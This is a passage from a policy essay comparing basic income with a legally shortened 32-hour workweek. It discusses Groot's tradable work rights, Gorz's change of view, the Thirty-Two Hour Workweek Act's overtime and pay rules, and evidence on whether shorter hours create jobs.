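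They say their case does not depend on robots causing mass unemployment, a prediction they doubt. But they think technology and globalisation are widening the gap between high and low earners, which makes policies built around lifelong full-time jobs less effective. Other supporters now give automation a larger role. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) argues that economies have relied on jobs to give people money to spend, and that businesses will lose customers too if automation weakens this link. Mureithi also warns that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win acceptance for disruption while keeping the gains.

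The usual objection to the inheritance argument is that people who can work should not live off the labour of those who do. Van Parijs and Vanderborght answer that it is hard to tell people who can't work from people who won't, and that a good deal of useful work is unpaid, much of it done by women. A basic income would also leave workers better off than people who choose not to work, because workers would receive wages on top of it. They accept reciprocity as the right rule for a shared project such as a family meal or a street party, but they don't think it should decide who gets a share of what earlier generations left behind.

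Someone who accepts that the inheritance is common property might still want to hand it out differently. Robert van der Veen and Loek Groot, two Dutch academics sympathetic to basic income, pointed out that the same tax revenue could pay for packages of work and income that everyone could manage. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reply that the state shouldn't reward one idea of a good life over another. If it pays people to work, they argue, it could equally well pay them according to how often they pray or jump on one foot.

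The comparison is clever but not quite fair. Prayers and jumps produce nothing that the state could tax, whereas a basic income depends on enough people continuing to do paid work. This gives a government a practical reason to favour paid work over prayer or jumping, though the reason weakens as machines take over more production.

### Ten people and eight jobs

The economist Groot makes a different argument, starting from a shortage of jobs. In *Basic income, unemployment and job scarcity* (2016, first published in 2004), he proposes that everyone should have an equal right to work and be free to sell that right. He finds that this arrangement is equivalent to an income tax that pays for a basic income.

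Suppose, for example, that ten people want work but employers offer only eight full-time jobs, each paying $500 a week. Each person therefore gets four-fifths of a right to work. A full-time job requires a whole right, so anyone who wants one has to buy another fifth.

Suppose a whole right trades at $100 a week. A full-time worker earning $500 pays $20 for the missing fifth and keeps $480. Someone who doesn't work sells four-fifths of a right for $80. Eight workers each buying a fifth need 1.6 rights in total, the same amount that the two non-workers sell.

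The price settles where the right number of people choose not to work. At $100, a worker ends up $400 a week ahead of a non-worker. If fewer than two people were willing to give up a job on those terms, the excess buyers would bid up the price, narrowing the gap until two people preferred the free time.

A 20% tax on wages gives the same result. Each of the eight workers pays $100, which raises $800, and the government pays $80 to each of the ten people. Workers end up with $500 − $100 + $80 = $480, and non-workers with $80. The $100 tax replaces the price of a whole right, and the $80 basic income replaces the value of each person's initial share.

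| | Full-time worker | Person without work |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | $500 | $0 |
| Tradable rights at $100 each | $480 | $80 |
| 20% tax and a basic income | $480 | $80 |
| Equal hours for all ten | $400 for 32 hours | (nobody) |

The last row shows what happens if nobody may trade. Eight jobs of 40 hours make 320 hours of work, so each of the ten people works 32 hours and earns $400. In this example, a 32-hour week with reduced pay is Groot's scheme without trading. Basic income lets people who value time more than money swap with people who prefer money, leaving both better off by their own standards.

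Supporters of shorter hours can object that the trade affects other people. If the same two people always sell, the town divides into workers and non-workers, which is the outcome Dimick most wants to avoid. The poorest might also sell because they can't find a job worth having, which would make the trade less voluntary than it looks.

Groot's argument improves the answer to the charge of living off others. Where jobs are scarce, someone who stays out of work has given up a place that another person wanted, and the payment is the price of that place. The payment also goes to people who could never have used their right, so a disabled person in the example gets $80 like anyone else out of work.

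The size of the basic income this argument supports depends on how scarce jobs are. If there are ten jobs for ten people, each person has a right to a whole job, nobody needs to buy anyone else's share, and the payment is zero. In a country with 4% unemployment, the argument therefore supports only a small basic income, unless Van Parijs is right that good jobs are always scarce because employers pay more than they need to.

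Groot's main claim is that the payment should rise as jobs become scarcer, which gives him a reason to oppose cutting unemployment benefits in a recession. In the ten-person example, the payment rises only if the price of a right rises enough. With six jobs, each person starts with three-fifths of a right, and the price has to rise to persuade four people to stay out of work. If it rises to $150, a non-worker gets $90, which is more than before, but if it rises only to $120, he gets $72, which is less.

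If only one job were left, even a price equal to its entire $500 wage would give each person at most $50. A payment funded from wages eventually shrinks as work disappears, so in a heavily automated economy a government would have to fund the payment by taxing profits or owning some of the machines.

### Why André Gorz changed his mind

André Gorz, an Austrian-born French philosopher, argued for each policy in turn, starting with strong support for shorter hours. In *Critique of Economic Reason*, he wanted to guarantee everyone an income for life but insisted that they earn it.

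Gorz (1989) calls a guaranteed minimum income the wages of "social exclusion" in the section *The Right to an Income and The Right to Work*. He thought rights had to rest on duties, and wrote of society, "If it asks nothing of me, it rejects me." In his view, a society that paid people and expected nothing in return was telling them it did not need them, and it could withdraw the money whenever it liked.

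Gorz also feared that employers would take advantage of a basic income, which could subsidise temporary jobs. Under the English poor laws of the late eighteenth century, parishes topped up the incomes of the rural poor. This, he said, allowed landowners to replace permanent labourers with casual ones, whom they sent home after the harvest to live on parish money. He saw a parallel in the modern growth of temporary jobs.

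His alternative was to cut the full-time year from 1,600 hours to 1,000 over 15 to 20 years without loss of income. People could work those hours in whatever pattern suited them, such as one week in two or six months a year. They could also work 5,000 hours over five years and take long breaks to study, raise children or care for a dying relative. Employers would pay for the hours worked, and a social fund would send a "second cheque" to make up the difference.

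Gorz had little patience with the question of what to do about people who refused to work. Someone who fell too far behind on their hours would get one or two warning letters, then lose the second cheque. He thought this no more oppressive than paying a restaurant bill. In return, society would owe everyone the chance to do their share of the work.

This plan answers much of the objection about universality, because it gives everybody a right to work and an income that continues between jobs. It does less for people who will never be able to work. Gorz accepted that welfare benefits might be needed for a while, but he aimed to remove the conditions that excluded people from production.

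By 1997 he had changed his mind and supported an unconditional income. In *Misères du présent, richesse du possible*, later translated as *Reclaiming Work*, he gave up the link between income and hours, partly because he thought hours no longer measured work. He argued that knowledge and imagination had become the main productive forces, and that people developed them throughout their lives, often outside any job. A programmer might solve a problem in the shower after a week of getting nowhere at her desk, and it would be hard to say how many hours of work the solution took.

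He also came to think that a work requirement would spoil the activities he most wanted to protect. If care and voluntary work counted towards the required hours, people would do them for the money and officials would have to check up on them. If such work did not count, carers would be penalised. An unconditional income would let people look after a relative or run a theatre group for its own sake.

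His argument about measurement is persuasive for programmers but less so for cleaners, bus drivers and care workers, whose hours are still easy to count. His argument about care applies more widely, because any scheme that pays people for taking part in society has to decide what counts as taking part.

Because Gorz still feared subsidising bad jobs, he insisted that a basic income be large enough to live on, so that people could refuse poor wages. He also continued to support shorter hours and wanted the two policies together.

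### What supporters of shorter hours can reply

Dimick says little about people outside employment, and mostly while criticising basic income. Like Anderson, he objects that an equal payment would be too small for carers and for disabled people with special expenses. He thinks most people who gained overall from a basic income would prefer education, training or unemployment insurance, because these would help them take part in ordinary working life.

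The implied answer to the objection is that working-hours law covers people with jobs and the welfare state supports everyone else. This is reasonable, since nobody proposes a 32-hour week as the whole of social policy, but it leaves people outside work with whatever the welfare state already gives them. The parental leave that Dimick would add does nothing for a woman who left her job years ago to look after her father with dementia. A shorter week would help her only indirectly, for example if her brother had Fridays off and used them to share the care.

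His stronger reply is that shorter hours would create jobs for some of the people who now have none, because employers would need to hire to replace the lost hours. If the 46 full-time employees in every 100 adults each worked eight fewer hours a week, they would free 368 hours, enough for 11 or 12 new jobs of 32 hours. About 5 in every 100 adults are either unemployed or outside the labour force but want a job.

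If employers replaced only two-fifths of the hours lost to a shorter week, there would in theory be enough work for everyone who says they want it. But the evidence on how many hours employers replace is mixed, and the new jobs would often require skills that applicants lack. More than a quarter of unemployed Americans in August 2026 had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, and employers may be slow to hire them.

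Some part-timers might also benefit. In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4.8 million people, fewer than 2 in every 100 adults, who worked part time but wanted full-time jobs. They would be well placed to take over hours that their full-time colleagues gave up.

Even if all this hiring happened, it would help at most 7 of the 52 adults whom a shorter week leaves out. Many of the other 45 are retired, and some are content with their hours. The reply works well for people who want a job and can do one, but it offers nothing to people who can't work or whose work no employer pays for.

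### How universal a basic income would be

Basic income has gaps too, because its supporters disagree about who should receive it. Dimick notes that some would pay only citizens, while others would include all legal permanent residents. They also disagree about children and pensioners. Under the narrower rules, a migrant on a temporary visa could work full time, pay the tax that funds the scheme and receive nothing. A law on working hours applies to the job, so she would get the shorter week along with her colleagues.

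Everyone who qualifies gets the payment, but Van Parijs acknowledges that high earners will pay for their own basic income and part of other people's. For the accountant on $60,000, then, basic income is universal mainly in the sense that she would still receive it if she lost her job.

The most serious limit is the size of the payment. An income of $6,000 a year comes to $500 a month, which would not cover rent in most American cities. Because the payment goes to individuals, a couple sharing a flat would get $1,000 a month between them, while someone living alone would have to cover the rent from $500.

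Van Parijs accepts that some people would still need means-tested top-ups at any sensible level of basic income. He expects fewer people to depend on them, and those who do to lose less when they start earning, because they would keep the basic income. He and Vanderborght also want to keep public health care and education, which they count as part of what everyone is owed. They concede that if these services became more expensive, less might be left for cash payments.

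A disabled woman who needs three hours of help a day could not pay for it with a basic income of $500 a month. Under either policy, she would have to apply for a further benefit and prove that she needed it. With a basic income, she would at least have the $500 while she waited for the decision.

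## How the proposals for a 32-hour week compare

The most prominent American proposal for a 32-hour week is the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, reintroduced it on September 8, 2026. In *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, published by his office, Sanders called it a way to share the gains from AI and robotics with working families, "with no loss in pay or benefits."

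Other proposals rely on trials, state laws or union contracts. The proposals differ mainly in whether employers must take part, what happens to weekly pay, and who covers the cost of the hours no longer worked.

### What the bill would do

The bill would lower the overtime threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act from 40 hours a week to 32. Employers could still ask for longer weeks if they paid time and a half for the extra hours.

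The bill would also add two daily rules, time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. Sataua (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* that federal law currently has no daily overtime. These rules would discourage compressed weeks. A warehouse worker on $20 an hour who does three twelve-hour shifts a week now earns $720, with no overtime. Under the bill, four hours of each shift would count as overtime, and she would earn $840.

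The U.S. Congress' *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024), the Senate version that Sanders introduced, would set the weekly threshold at 38 hours for the first year, starting at least 180 days after enactment, then lower it to 36, 34 and 32 hours at yearly intervals. WPXI's *Bill introduced to cut full-time workweek to 32 hours, or pay overtime* (2026) gives the same steps for the new bill. The sponsors describe a four-year transition, though under the 2024 wording the 32-hour threshold could take effect after three and a half years.

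The biggest change since Takano's first attempt is the protection of weekly pay. The U.S. Congress' *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2021) had the same steps and daily overtime but did not protect weekly wages, and neither did the *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2023). Under either bill, an employer could have cut a worker earning $20 an hour from 40 hours to 32 and paid her $640 a week instead of $800.

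Sanders's 2024 version added a clause that bars employers from reducing a worker's "total workweek compensation rate", regular rate or benefits because the new threshold applies to her. The sponsors promise the same protection for pay and benefits in the 2026 bill. The 2024 version also lowered the threshold for domestic workers in private households, whom the earlier texts had left at 40 hours.

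### Weekly pay under the bill

Someone earning $20 an hour who moves from 40 hours to 32 must still be paid $800 a week, so her hourly rate rises to $25.

If an employer keeps a worker at 40 hours, her pay depends on her "regular rate", the hourly rate used to calculate overtime. The 2024 text does not define this term, so the existing Act's definition would apply. Under that definition, the regular rate is roughly the week's pay, excluding overtime premiums and items such as gifts, divided by the hours worked. Someone who has always worked 40 hours for $800 has a regular rate of $20, so with the last eight hours counted as overtime she would earn $880.

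But suppose the employer first moves her to 32 hours at $800, and a month later asks her to work 40 again. Her regular rate is now $25, so each of the eight extra hours costs $37.50 and she earns $1,100 for the week.

| Overtime threshold | Hourly rate that keeps weekly pay at $800 | Pay for 40 hours if the regular rate stays at $20 | Pay for 40 hours if the regular rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
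| 38 hours | $21.05 | $820 | $863 |
| 36 hours | $22.22 | $840 | $933 |
| 34 hours | $23.53 | $860 | $1,012 |
| 32 hours | $25.00 | $880 | $1,100 |

The difference could decide whether the bill shortens anyone's week. If the employer needs 40 hours of work from this job and the regular rate stays at $20, keeping the same person on for all 40 hours costs $880. Cutting her to 32 hours costs $800, and hiring a part-timer at $20 an hour for the other eight adds $160, for a total of $960. The employer therefore saves $80 a week by keeping the 40-hour week. If the regular rate rises to $25, keeping her on for 40 hours costs $1,100, and splitting the job is cheaper even if the part-timer also gets $25 an hour.

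At the lower rate, the bill would mostly give a raise to people who keep working 40 hours. They may welcome the raise, but it would not spread work among more people. Congress could settle which rate applies by defining the regular rate as the old weekly wage divided by the new overtime threshold.

The clause stops employers from getting around the law by cutting the base hourly rate. Without it, an employer could keep the 40-hour week and lower the rate to $18.18, and the weekly wage with overtime would still be $800.

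The protection doesn't help new hires, who have no earlier wage to protect, so an employer could advertise a 32-hour job at $20 an hour and pay $640 a week. As new hires replaced existing staff, full pay for 32 hours would depend on how hard employers had to compete for workers. The clause also covers only cuts made because of the new threshold. If a shop reduces hours and wages in the same month that its sales fall, a court might have to decide whether the threshold or the fall in sales was the reason.

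### Who would be covered, and the bill's prospects

The bill applies only to nonexempt employees, those with a right to overtime pay. Employers can generally exempt managers, administrators and professionals who earn more than a set salary, which is now $35,568 a year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Restoring Overtime Pay Act of 2026 Fact Sheet* (2026). An assistant manager earning $40,000 might therefore get nothing from a 32-hour threshold.

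*Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026), a release from Rep. Mark Takano's office, reports that just 8% of full-time salaried workers now qualify for overtime based on salary alone, down from nearly 63% in 1975. Others qualify because of the work they do. The bill would raise the salary limit in steps, to $65,000 in 2028 and $75,000 in 2029. The overtime rules would then cover Dimick's accountant on $60,000, and so would the 32-hour week if Congress passed both bills.

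Congress is unlikely to pass either soon. The House version of the 32-hour bill, H.R. 10323, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce the day Takano introduced it (FastDemocracy, *HR 10323*, 2026). Republicans controlled both chambers at the time. Rosanes (2026), in *32-hour workweek bill revives an old benefits eligibility question*, counts four introductions since 2021, none of which got beyond committee. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

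*Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the Service Employees International Union among the bill's supporters.

### The laws of the 1930s

Senator Hugo Black's 30-hour bill of 1933 was much stricter. It would have barred from interstate commerce any goods made by people who worked more than five days a week or six hours a day, so an employer could not have bought extra hours by paying a premium. The Senate passed it by 53 votes to 30, as Sanders recalled at the hearing published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024). (HELP stands for Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.)

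Black's bill had no rule on wages. A factory worker who went from 48 hours a week to 30 could have lost more than a third of his pay. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, wanted a minimum wage added to the bill.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 took the milder approach of requiring overtime pay, and set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour. Overtime began after 44 hours a week in the first year, 42 in the second and 40 from 1940. Takano and Sanders have copied this method, including the two-hour reductions.

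The 1938 law is an encouraging precedent for the method, but less so for the size of the cut. Demand for labour was so weak in 1938 that the average factory week was already below 40 hours, so the new threshold changed little for many firms at first. Some firms had cut hours much earlier, including Ford, which Sataua notes gave its factory workers a five-day, 40-hour week in 1926. By contrast, a 32-hour threshold would be ten or eleven hours below today's average full-time week.

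### Pilots that hold output constant

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed a voluntary 32-hour week in April 2026. Government would encourage employers and unions to try it for a limited time, with no loss of pay and with output and service kept at the same level. If a trial worked, the employer could make the shorter week permanent or let staff bank the saved hours as paid leave.

Holding output constant is a demanding test. An insurance office that settles 1,000 claims in a 40-hour week has to settle the same number in 32 hours, so each hour must produce 25% more. If it does, the office can pay the same weekly wages without spending more per claim.

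A pilot that passes also creates no jobs. Suppose the office has 100 staff and AI makes each 25% more productive. Work that took 4,000 hours a week now takes 3,200. The office could lay off 20 people and keep 80 on 40 hours, or keep all 100 on 32. The pilot saves those 20 jobs, which is a benefit if automation is advancing quickly, but it doesn't help people who are already unemployed.

The shorter week also requires the employer to give up the savings from layoffs. Laying off 20 staff would cut the wage bill by a fifth, but with a shorter week the staff take the whole gain as time off. OpenAI's plan would have to make that attractive to employers. Because joining is voluntary, the firms that gain most from layoffs are the least likely to sign up.

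The output test suits some kinds of work much better than others. A programmer may finish the same project in four days, but a bus driver can't cover five days of routes in four, and a nurse can only care for patients while she is on the ward. A hospital that had to keep its service constant would need to hire more staff, so it would fail the cost test however well its nurses worked.

### State bills

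American states can set stricter overtime rules than the federal government, and several legislatures have considered doing so. Rhode Island's H7362 would have required employers with at least 500 employees to pay the 40-hour wage for a 32-hour week, plus overtime beyond 32 hours. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), which lists the bill as dead, a committee recommended in February 2026 that the state hold it for further study.

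Washington State's HB 2611 would require overtime pay after 32 hours, and was before the state House when the law firm Barnes & Thornburg described it to employers. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to establishing a 32-hour workweek* (2025) uses the same threshold. BillTrack50 lists another bill, apparently New York's, that would lower the threshold from 38 hours to 32 in the same steps as the federal bill. It went to a labour committee in January 2026.

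In 2023, Maryland legislators proposed a tax credit for employers who tested a 32-hour week without cutting pay, which would have moved part of the cost to taxpayers. The sponsors withdrew the bill. A credit makes it easier for firms to try a shorter week, but it also risks paying companies that would have shortened the week anyway.

A state law would put employers at a disadvantage against competitors in other states, a problem a federal law avoids. A Rhode Island manufacturer, for example, would compete with nearby Massachusetts firms that still pay overtime only after 40 hours. Nieswandt's shoe factory had the same problem with its rivals, over a larger area.

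### Union contracts

A union can protect a 32-hour week at a single employer, as one did at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter. The company already had a four-day, 32-hour week when its chief strategy officer, Jon Leland, testified at the 2024 Senate hearing, but managers can withdraw a company policy. In autumn 2025 the staff went on strike, partly to get the schedule into their contract, and the agreement that ended the strike protects it.

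A contract can be tailored to a workplace because the two sides can decide who covers Fridays, what happens in a busy month and how to treat part-timers. A national threshold cannot settle these details. But Kickstarter is a small technology company whose employees mostly work at computers, and its contract covers only the people in the union's bargaining unit.

The United Auto Workers asked Ford, General Motors and Stellantis for a 32-hour week in 2023 but won large pay rises instead. Its members were already demanding shorter hours in 1953, when Walter Reuther resisted their call for "30 for 40". Two years later, he told the Senate that a 30- or 35-hour week could be "an important shock absorber" while automation spread.

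Union contracts alone would leave most Americans at 40 hours, since so few private-sector workers belong to unions. The contracts may still be useful because they show which kinds of work can be done in four days a week.

### Other countries

No country has a general 32-hour law. France comes closest among the large economies, with a legal week of 35 hours that took effect for bigger firms in 2000 and for smaller ones in 2002. As with the American threshold, people can work longer if the employer pays a premium. The French government cut employers' payroll contributions to offset part of the rise in hourly labour costs, whereas the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act offers employers no money.

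Sanders wrote in a 2024 fact sheet, *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, that France was considering a cut to 32 hours. Parties on the French left have called for a 32-hour week, but it has not become law. He also put the working week in Norway and Denmark at about 37 hours. Unions and employers set those hours mainly through collective agreements, which cover far more of the workforce there than in the United States.

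These comparisons often include Belgium by mistake. Its workers may ask to do their full-time hours in four days, but this doesn't reduce the hours they work. Spain's government tried to lower the legal working week from 40 hours to 37.5, but the lower house of parliament rejected the bill in September 2025. Given that result, a cut of eight hours looks a long way off in most countries.

| Proposal or law | Instrument and timetable | Coverage | Weekly pay | Who bears the first cost | Status |
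|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act | Overtime threshold, falling in yearly steps from 38 hours to 32 | Nonexempt employees | Employers may not cut it | Employers | Sent to House committee, September 2026 |
| OpenAI's pilots | Voluntary trials for a limited time | Staff of firms that join | Unchanged | Nobody, if output holds | Proposal |
| Rhode Island H7362 | State overtime threshold of 32 hours | Employers with at least 500 staff | Same as for 40 hours | Employers | Dead |
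| Maryland tax credit | Subsidised trials | Staff of firms that join | Unchanged | Employers and taxpayers | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| Kickstarter contract | Collective agreement | The bargaining unit | Unchanged | The company | Agreed in 2025 |
| France's 35-hour week | National overtime threshold, from 2000 | Most employees | Mostly maintained | Employers and the state | In force |

### Small firms and prices

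Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, then the senior Republican on the Senate committee, made the fullest case against the bill at the 2024 hearing. He argued that a rise of at least 25% in hourly pay would "destroy some employers" and lead others to move jobs abroad, replace people with machines or raise prices. He worried most about small businesses that already struggled to find staff and would have the same people for fewer hours.

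His example of a family restaurant is a good one, because AI may save an insurance office a great deal of time but it doesn't wait tables. The bill sets the same threshold for both businesses, on the grounds that technology has made workers in general more productive. The restaurant would therefore have to pay for productivity gains made in other businesses.

The effect on prices need not be ruinous. Suppose wages make up $30 of every $100 that a restaurant spends, and it keeps the same opening hours. Paying 25% more for each hour of work would add $7.50 to that $100, and passing all of it on to customers would raise prices by about 7.5%, spread over the four steps. Customers would notice this one-time increase, but it is not the lasting inflation that Cassidy's phrase "napalm upon the fire" suggests. A restaurant with thin profits and cheaper competitors nearby might still close.

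Rhode Island's exemption for employers with fewer than 500 staff would spare a small restaurant the cost of a shorter week, but its waiters would stay on 40 hours. The federal bill adds no such exemption. Payroll relief like France's would shift part of the cost to taxpayers and let the waiters have the shorter week.

Cassidy also claimed, incorrectly, that Japan cut its working week from 46 hours to 30 between 1988 and 1996 and that output fell by 20%. Japan lowered its legal week to 40 hours over that period, and its economy was larger in 1996 than in 1988.

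His warning about machines deserves more attention than the bill's supporters give it. If a higher hourly wage makes automation more attractive to employers, a policy meant to cope with the loss of work would speed up that loss. The size of the effect would depend on whether machines can do the job, so the risk is probably greater for a checkout assistant than for a plumber.

Some of the other objections are weaker. Fortune (2024) reported critics' complaint that a shorter week would force companies to hire more people or lose productivity. Supporters of work-sharing want companies to hire more people, although employers would have to pay for it. According to Rosanes, the Society for Human Resource Management, which represents personnel managers, opposed earlier versions as too uniform and as a burden on firms that operate in several states. The complaint about uniformity is fair, but the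 burden on multi-state firms is a better argument against differing state laws than against one federal rule.

David McIntosh, president of the free-market group Club for Growth, objects to the measure, warning that workers could lose jobs and benefits and that it could make life "more unaffordable" for them. Bennett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 32-hour workweek plan could make life 'more unaffordable'*, and WPXI both reported his warning.

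Health benefits complicate the move to a 32-hour week. Under the Affordable Care Act, larger employers must offer health coverage to people who average at least 30 hours a week, or face a penalty. Someone working 32 hours is only two hours above that minimum, and Cassidy thought employers would cut workers' hours below 30. The 2024 clause forbids employers to cut benefits because of the new 32-hour threshold, but it does not protect a new hire whose contract is for 29 hours.

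### Whether employers shorten the week on their own

Cassidy pointed out that federal law already allows any company to adopt a 32-hour week, and he was happy for companies to do so if it made them more competitive. On this view, if AI saves enough time, employers will offer shorter hours to attract staff, so no law is needed.

His view has some historical support, since Ford moved to a 40-hour week fourteen years before the law required it. Kickstarter and the companies in four-day-week trials have cut hours further. But companies volunteer for trials because they expect them to work, so good results there are weak evidence of what a typical employer will do when software saves its staff a few hours.

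The best direct evidence comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers during 2023 and 2024 in occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and most spent that time on other work. The researchers found no measurable effect on recorded hours or earnings in any occupation.

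This is evidence against the idea that saved time automatically becomes free time, but the savings were small. In a 37-hour week, 3% is little more than an hour, which is too little to reorganise an office around. AI has become far more capable since, and the study can't show what an employer would do with a saving of eight hours.

The longer American record is more discouraging. Productivity rose greatly in the half-century Schor studied, but very little of the gain went into shorter hours. Some of this may reflect workers' wish for more pay, but employers also have reasons not to shorten hours. Dun & Bradstreet's technology chief saw the hours saved by AI as a chance to get more done, and Sataua describes a wider race among companies to produce more with fewer people.

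Supporters of the bill often cite an estimate that AI could let 35 million Americans, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Sataua attributes the estimate to a 2026 analysis by Schor, but the same numbers appeared in Sanders's fact sheet in 2024. The estimate assumes, rather than predicts, that employers will turn the gains from AI into time off.

Sanders's press release also cites the American Psychological Association for the claim that about 80% of workers would be happier and just as productive on four days a week. Yet 32-hour jobs are scarce, even if that many people want them and believe they would get as much done. One reason may be that managers doubt output would hold up. A company that closes on Fridays while its customers and rivals stay open also takes a risk that it would not face if everyone closed together. This is the strongest reason to think that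 a law could make the 32-hour week common when voluntary adoption has not.

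## Whether shorter hours create jobs

If a law did make the 32-hour week common, its effect on jobs would depend on what happened to output and productivity. Rearranging the hours identity gives

number of workers = output ÷ (output per hour × hours per worker)

A laundry that cleans 40,000 shirts a week, at 10 shirts an hour per worker, needs 4,000 hours of work, or 100 people at 40 hours each. If the week falls to 32 hours and nothing else changes, it needs 125 people, or 25% more. But if rested staff work 25% faster, cleaning 12.5 shirts an hour, it still needs only 100.

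The table shows these two cases and some in between, assuming everyone still earns $800 a week. Before the change, labour cost $2.00 per shirt.

| Shirts per hour at 32 hours | Workers needed | Labour cost per shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | $2.50 |
| 11 | 114 | $2.27 |
| 12 | 104 | $2.08 |
| 12.5 | 100 | $2.00 |

The table shows why a cut in working hours can't fully achieve both things its supporters often promise, creating jobs and paying for itself. A cut that pays for itself creates no jobs, as in the pilots that hold output constant.

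Somebody therefore has to pay for the 25 new workers in the first row. The laundry can absorb the cost or pass it on to its customers, or taxpayers can subsidise it. The existing staff can also cover it by accepting $640 for 32 hours, in which case 125 people cost the laundry the same as 100 did before. Governments and unions have tried all of these.

The conflict disappears if productivity has already risen for some other reason, as in the insurance office that AI made 25% more productive. If AI-guided machines raise the laundry's rate to 12.5 shirts an hour and the town has no more shirts to wash, a 32-hour week likewise saves 20 jobs, and the labour cost per shirt is no higher than before the machines arrived.

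### Why employers may not replace the hours

The formula holds output constant, but output can fall. If the laundry raises hourly wages by a quarter and puts up its prices, some customers will wash their own shirts. With 10% fewer shirts, it would need 112 or 113 people instead of 125.

Hiring can also be expensive even when the hourly wage stays the same, because some costs are per employee rather than per hour. Health insurance, training and payroll administration cost about as much for someone on 32 hours a week as for someone on 40. Suppose these fixed costs are $400 a week and the wage is $20 an hour. A new employee on 40 hours costs $1,200 a week, or $30 an hour, the same as overtime at time and a half. On 32 hours, the new employee costs $1,040 a week, or $32.50 an hour, so the employer saves money by paying existing staff $30 an hour for overtime instead.

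*The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) traces this argument to a 1988 model by the economists Lars Calmfors and Michael Hoel. In the model, fixed costs and overtime make the effect of shorter hours on jobs uncertain or negative, even if hourly pay does not rise. *How to achieve shorter working hours*, Skidelsky's report for Britain's Labour Party, repeats a similar observation by Schor that competition pushes American employers to work their existing staff longer, because each extra person adds training, management and insurance costs.

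When a government shortens the standard week, a firm whose staff already work overtime may not change its hours at all. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of longer working hours* describes the reverse case, in which the government lengthens the standard week and such a firm may reclassify some overtime as ordinary time, leaving total hours unchanged.

Skills are a further obstacle to creating jobs, as with the nurses and paralegals in Tabarrok's example. The problem is worst in small firms. If a garage's two mechanics each work eight fewer hours a week, the garage has 16 hours to fill, and it may not find a trained mechanic who wants a two-day job.

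In theory, shorter hours could also raise employment where an employer dominates the local job market. If such an employer would have to raise everybody's pay to attract one more worker, it may prefer to keep wages low and leave posts empty. A law that raises hourly pay and shortens the day removes that option and makes the jobs more attractive, so the employer may end up with more staff. Batut and colleagues accept that this could happen, at least for a time. Dimick's argument assumes this kind of labour market.

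Shorter weeks might also draw in people who can't work a full week. *Labour supply and welfare effects of the four-day work week scenarios*, a simulation for the European Union, predicts that more people would join the labour force, especially in eastern and southern Europe. But this prediction is about how many people would want jobs, and in a labour surplus there are already more of them than there are jobs.

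### When employers paid: Germany, Portugal and Chile

Hoping to create jobs, West German unions in metalworking and printing began to negotiate the standard week down from 40 hours in 1985, and other industries followed. Hunt (1996), in *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked to the Reductions of Standard Hours*, found that each hour off the standard week took between 0.85 and 1 hour off the actual week in manufacturing, so employers used little overtime to get around the agreements. Hourly pay rose by 2% to 3% for each hour cut, enough to keep monthly earnings level with those in other industries.

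*Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt, 1999) compared industries that had cut their hours by different amounts. An earlier version, covering 1984 to 1989, found that employment rose by 0.3% to 0.7% for each hour cut. Fully replacing that hour in a 40-hour week would take about 2.6% more workers, so employers had replaced between an eighth and a quarter of the lost time. When the data were extended to 1994, the gain disappeared, and Hunt concluded that the policy may have reduced employment.

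Unions and employers chose which industries would cut hours, which weakens the comparison. They may have agreed to shorter hours in industries they expected to do well, or in ones they expected to shrink anyway. The later years also include German reunification, which affected some industries much more than others.

Portugal is a cleaner case, because the government imposed the change. A law of 1996 cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40 in two steps and forbade employers to reduce monthly pay. Firms got no subsidy. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, compared firms that had at least one worker above the new limit with firms that had none. In the affected firms:

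- average weekly hours fell by about 2.5, or 6%, and hourly pay rose by about 6%
- employment fell by about 2%, and total hours worked by about 9%
- sales fell by 4%, while sales per hour rose by 4.4%

Portuguese law made dismissal difficult, so the firms shrank by hiring fewer people. Existing staff kept their jobs and pay and gained some free time. This hurt people looking for work, whom work-sharing is supposed to help.

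In 2010, Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same law. They compared local labour markets, each covering one sector in one region, and found that employment grew faster where the law affected more workers. Asai and colleagues know of no other modern study in which a cut in standard hours was associated with more jobs.

The difference could come from the unit of comparison, since a study of existing firms misses new businesses and people who found work elsewhere. But Asai and colleagues also point out that some Portuguese employers had been negotiating shorter hours since 1990, and that earlier research ignored this. They left those firms out of their main comparison. Such details matter here because two of the three researchers had found no effect on employment in an earlier paper.

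Chile cut its standard week from 48 hours to 45 in 2005. Rafael Sánchez followed individual workers and found that those whose hours fell were no more likely to lose their jobs. Research on Brazil's 1988 cut from 48 hours to 44 found the same. These findings are reassuring for people who already have jobs, but following workers over time can't show whether employers hired anyone new. In Portugal the whole adjustment happened in hiring, so a study like Sánchez's would have missed it.

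### When taxpayers helped: France

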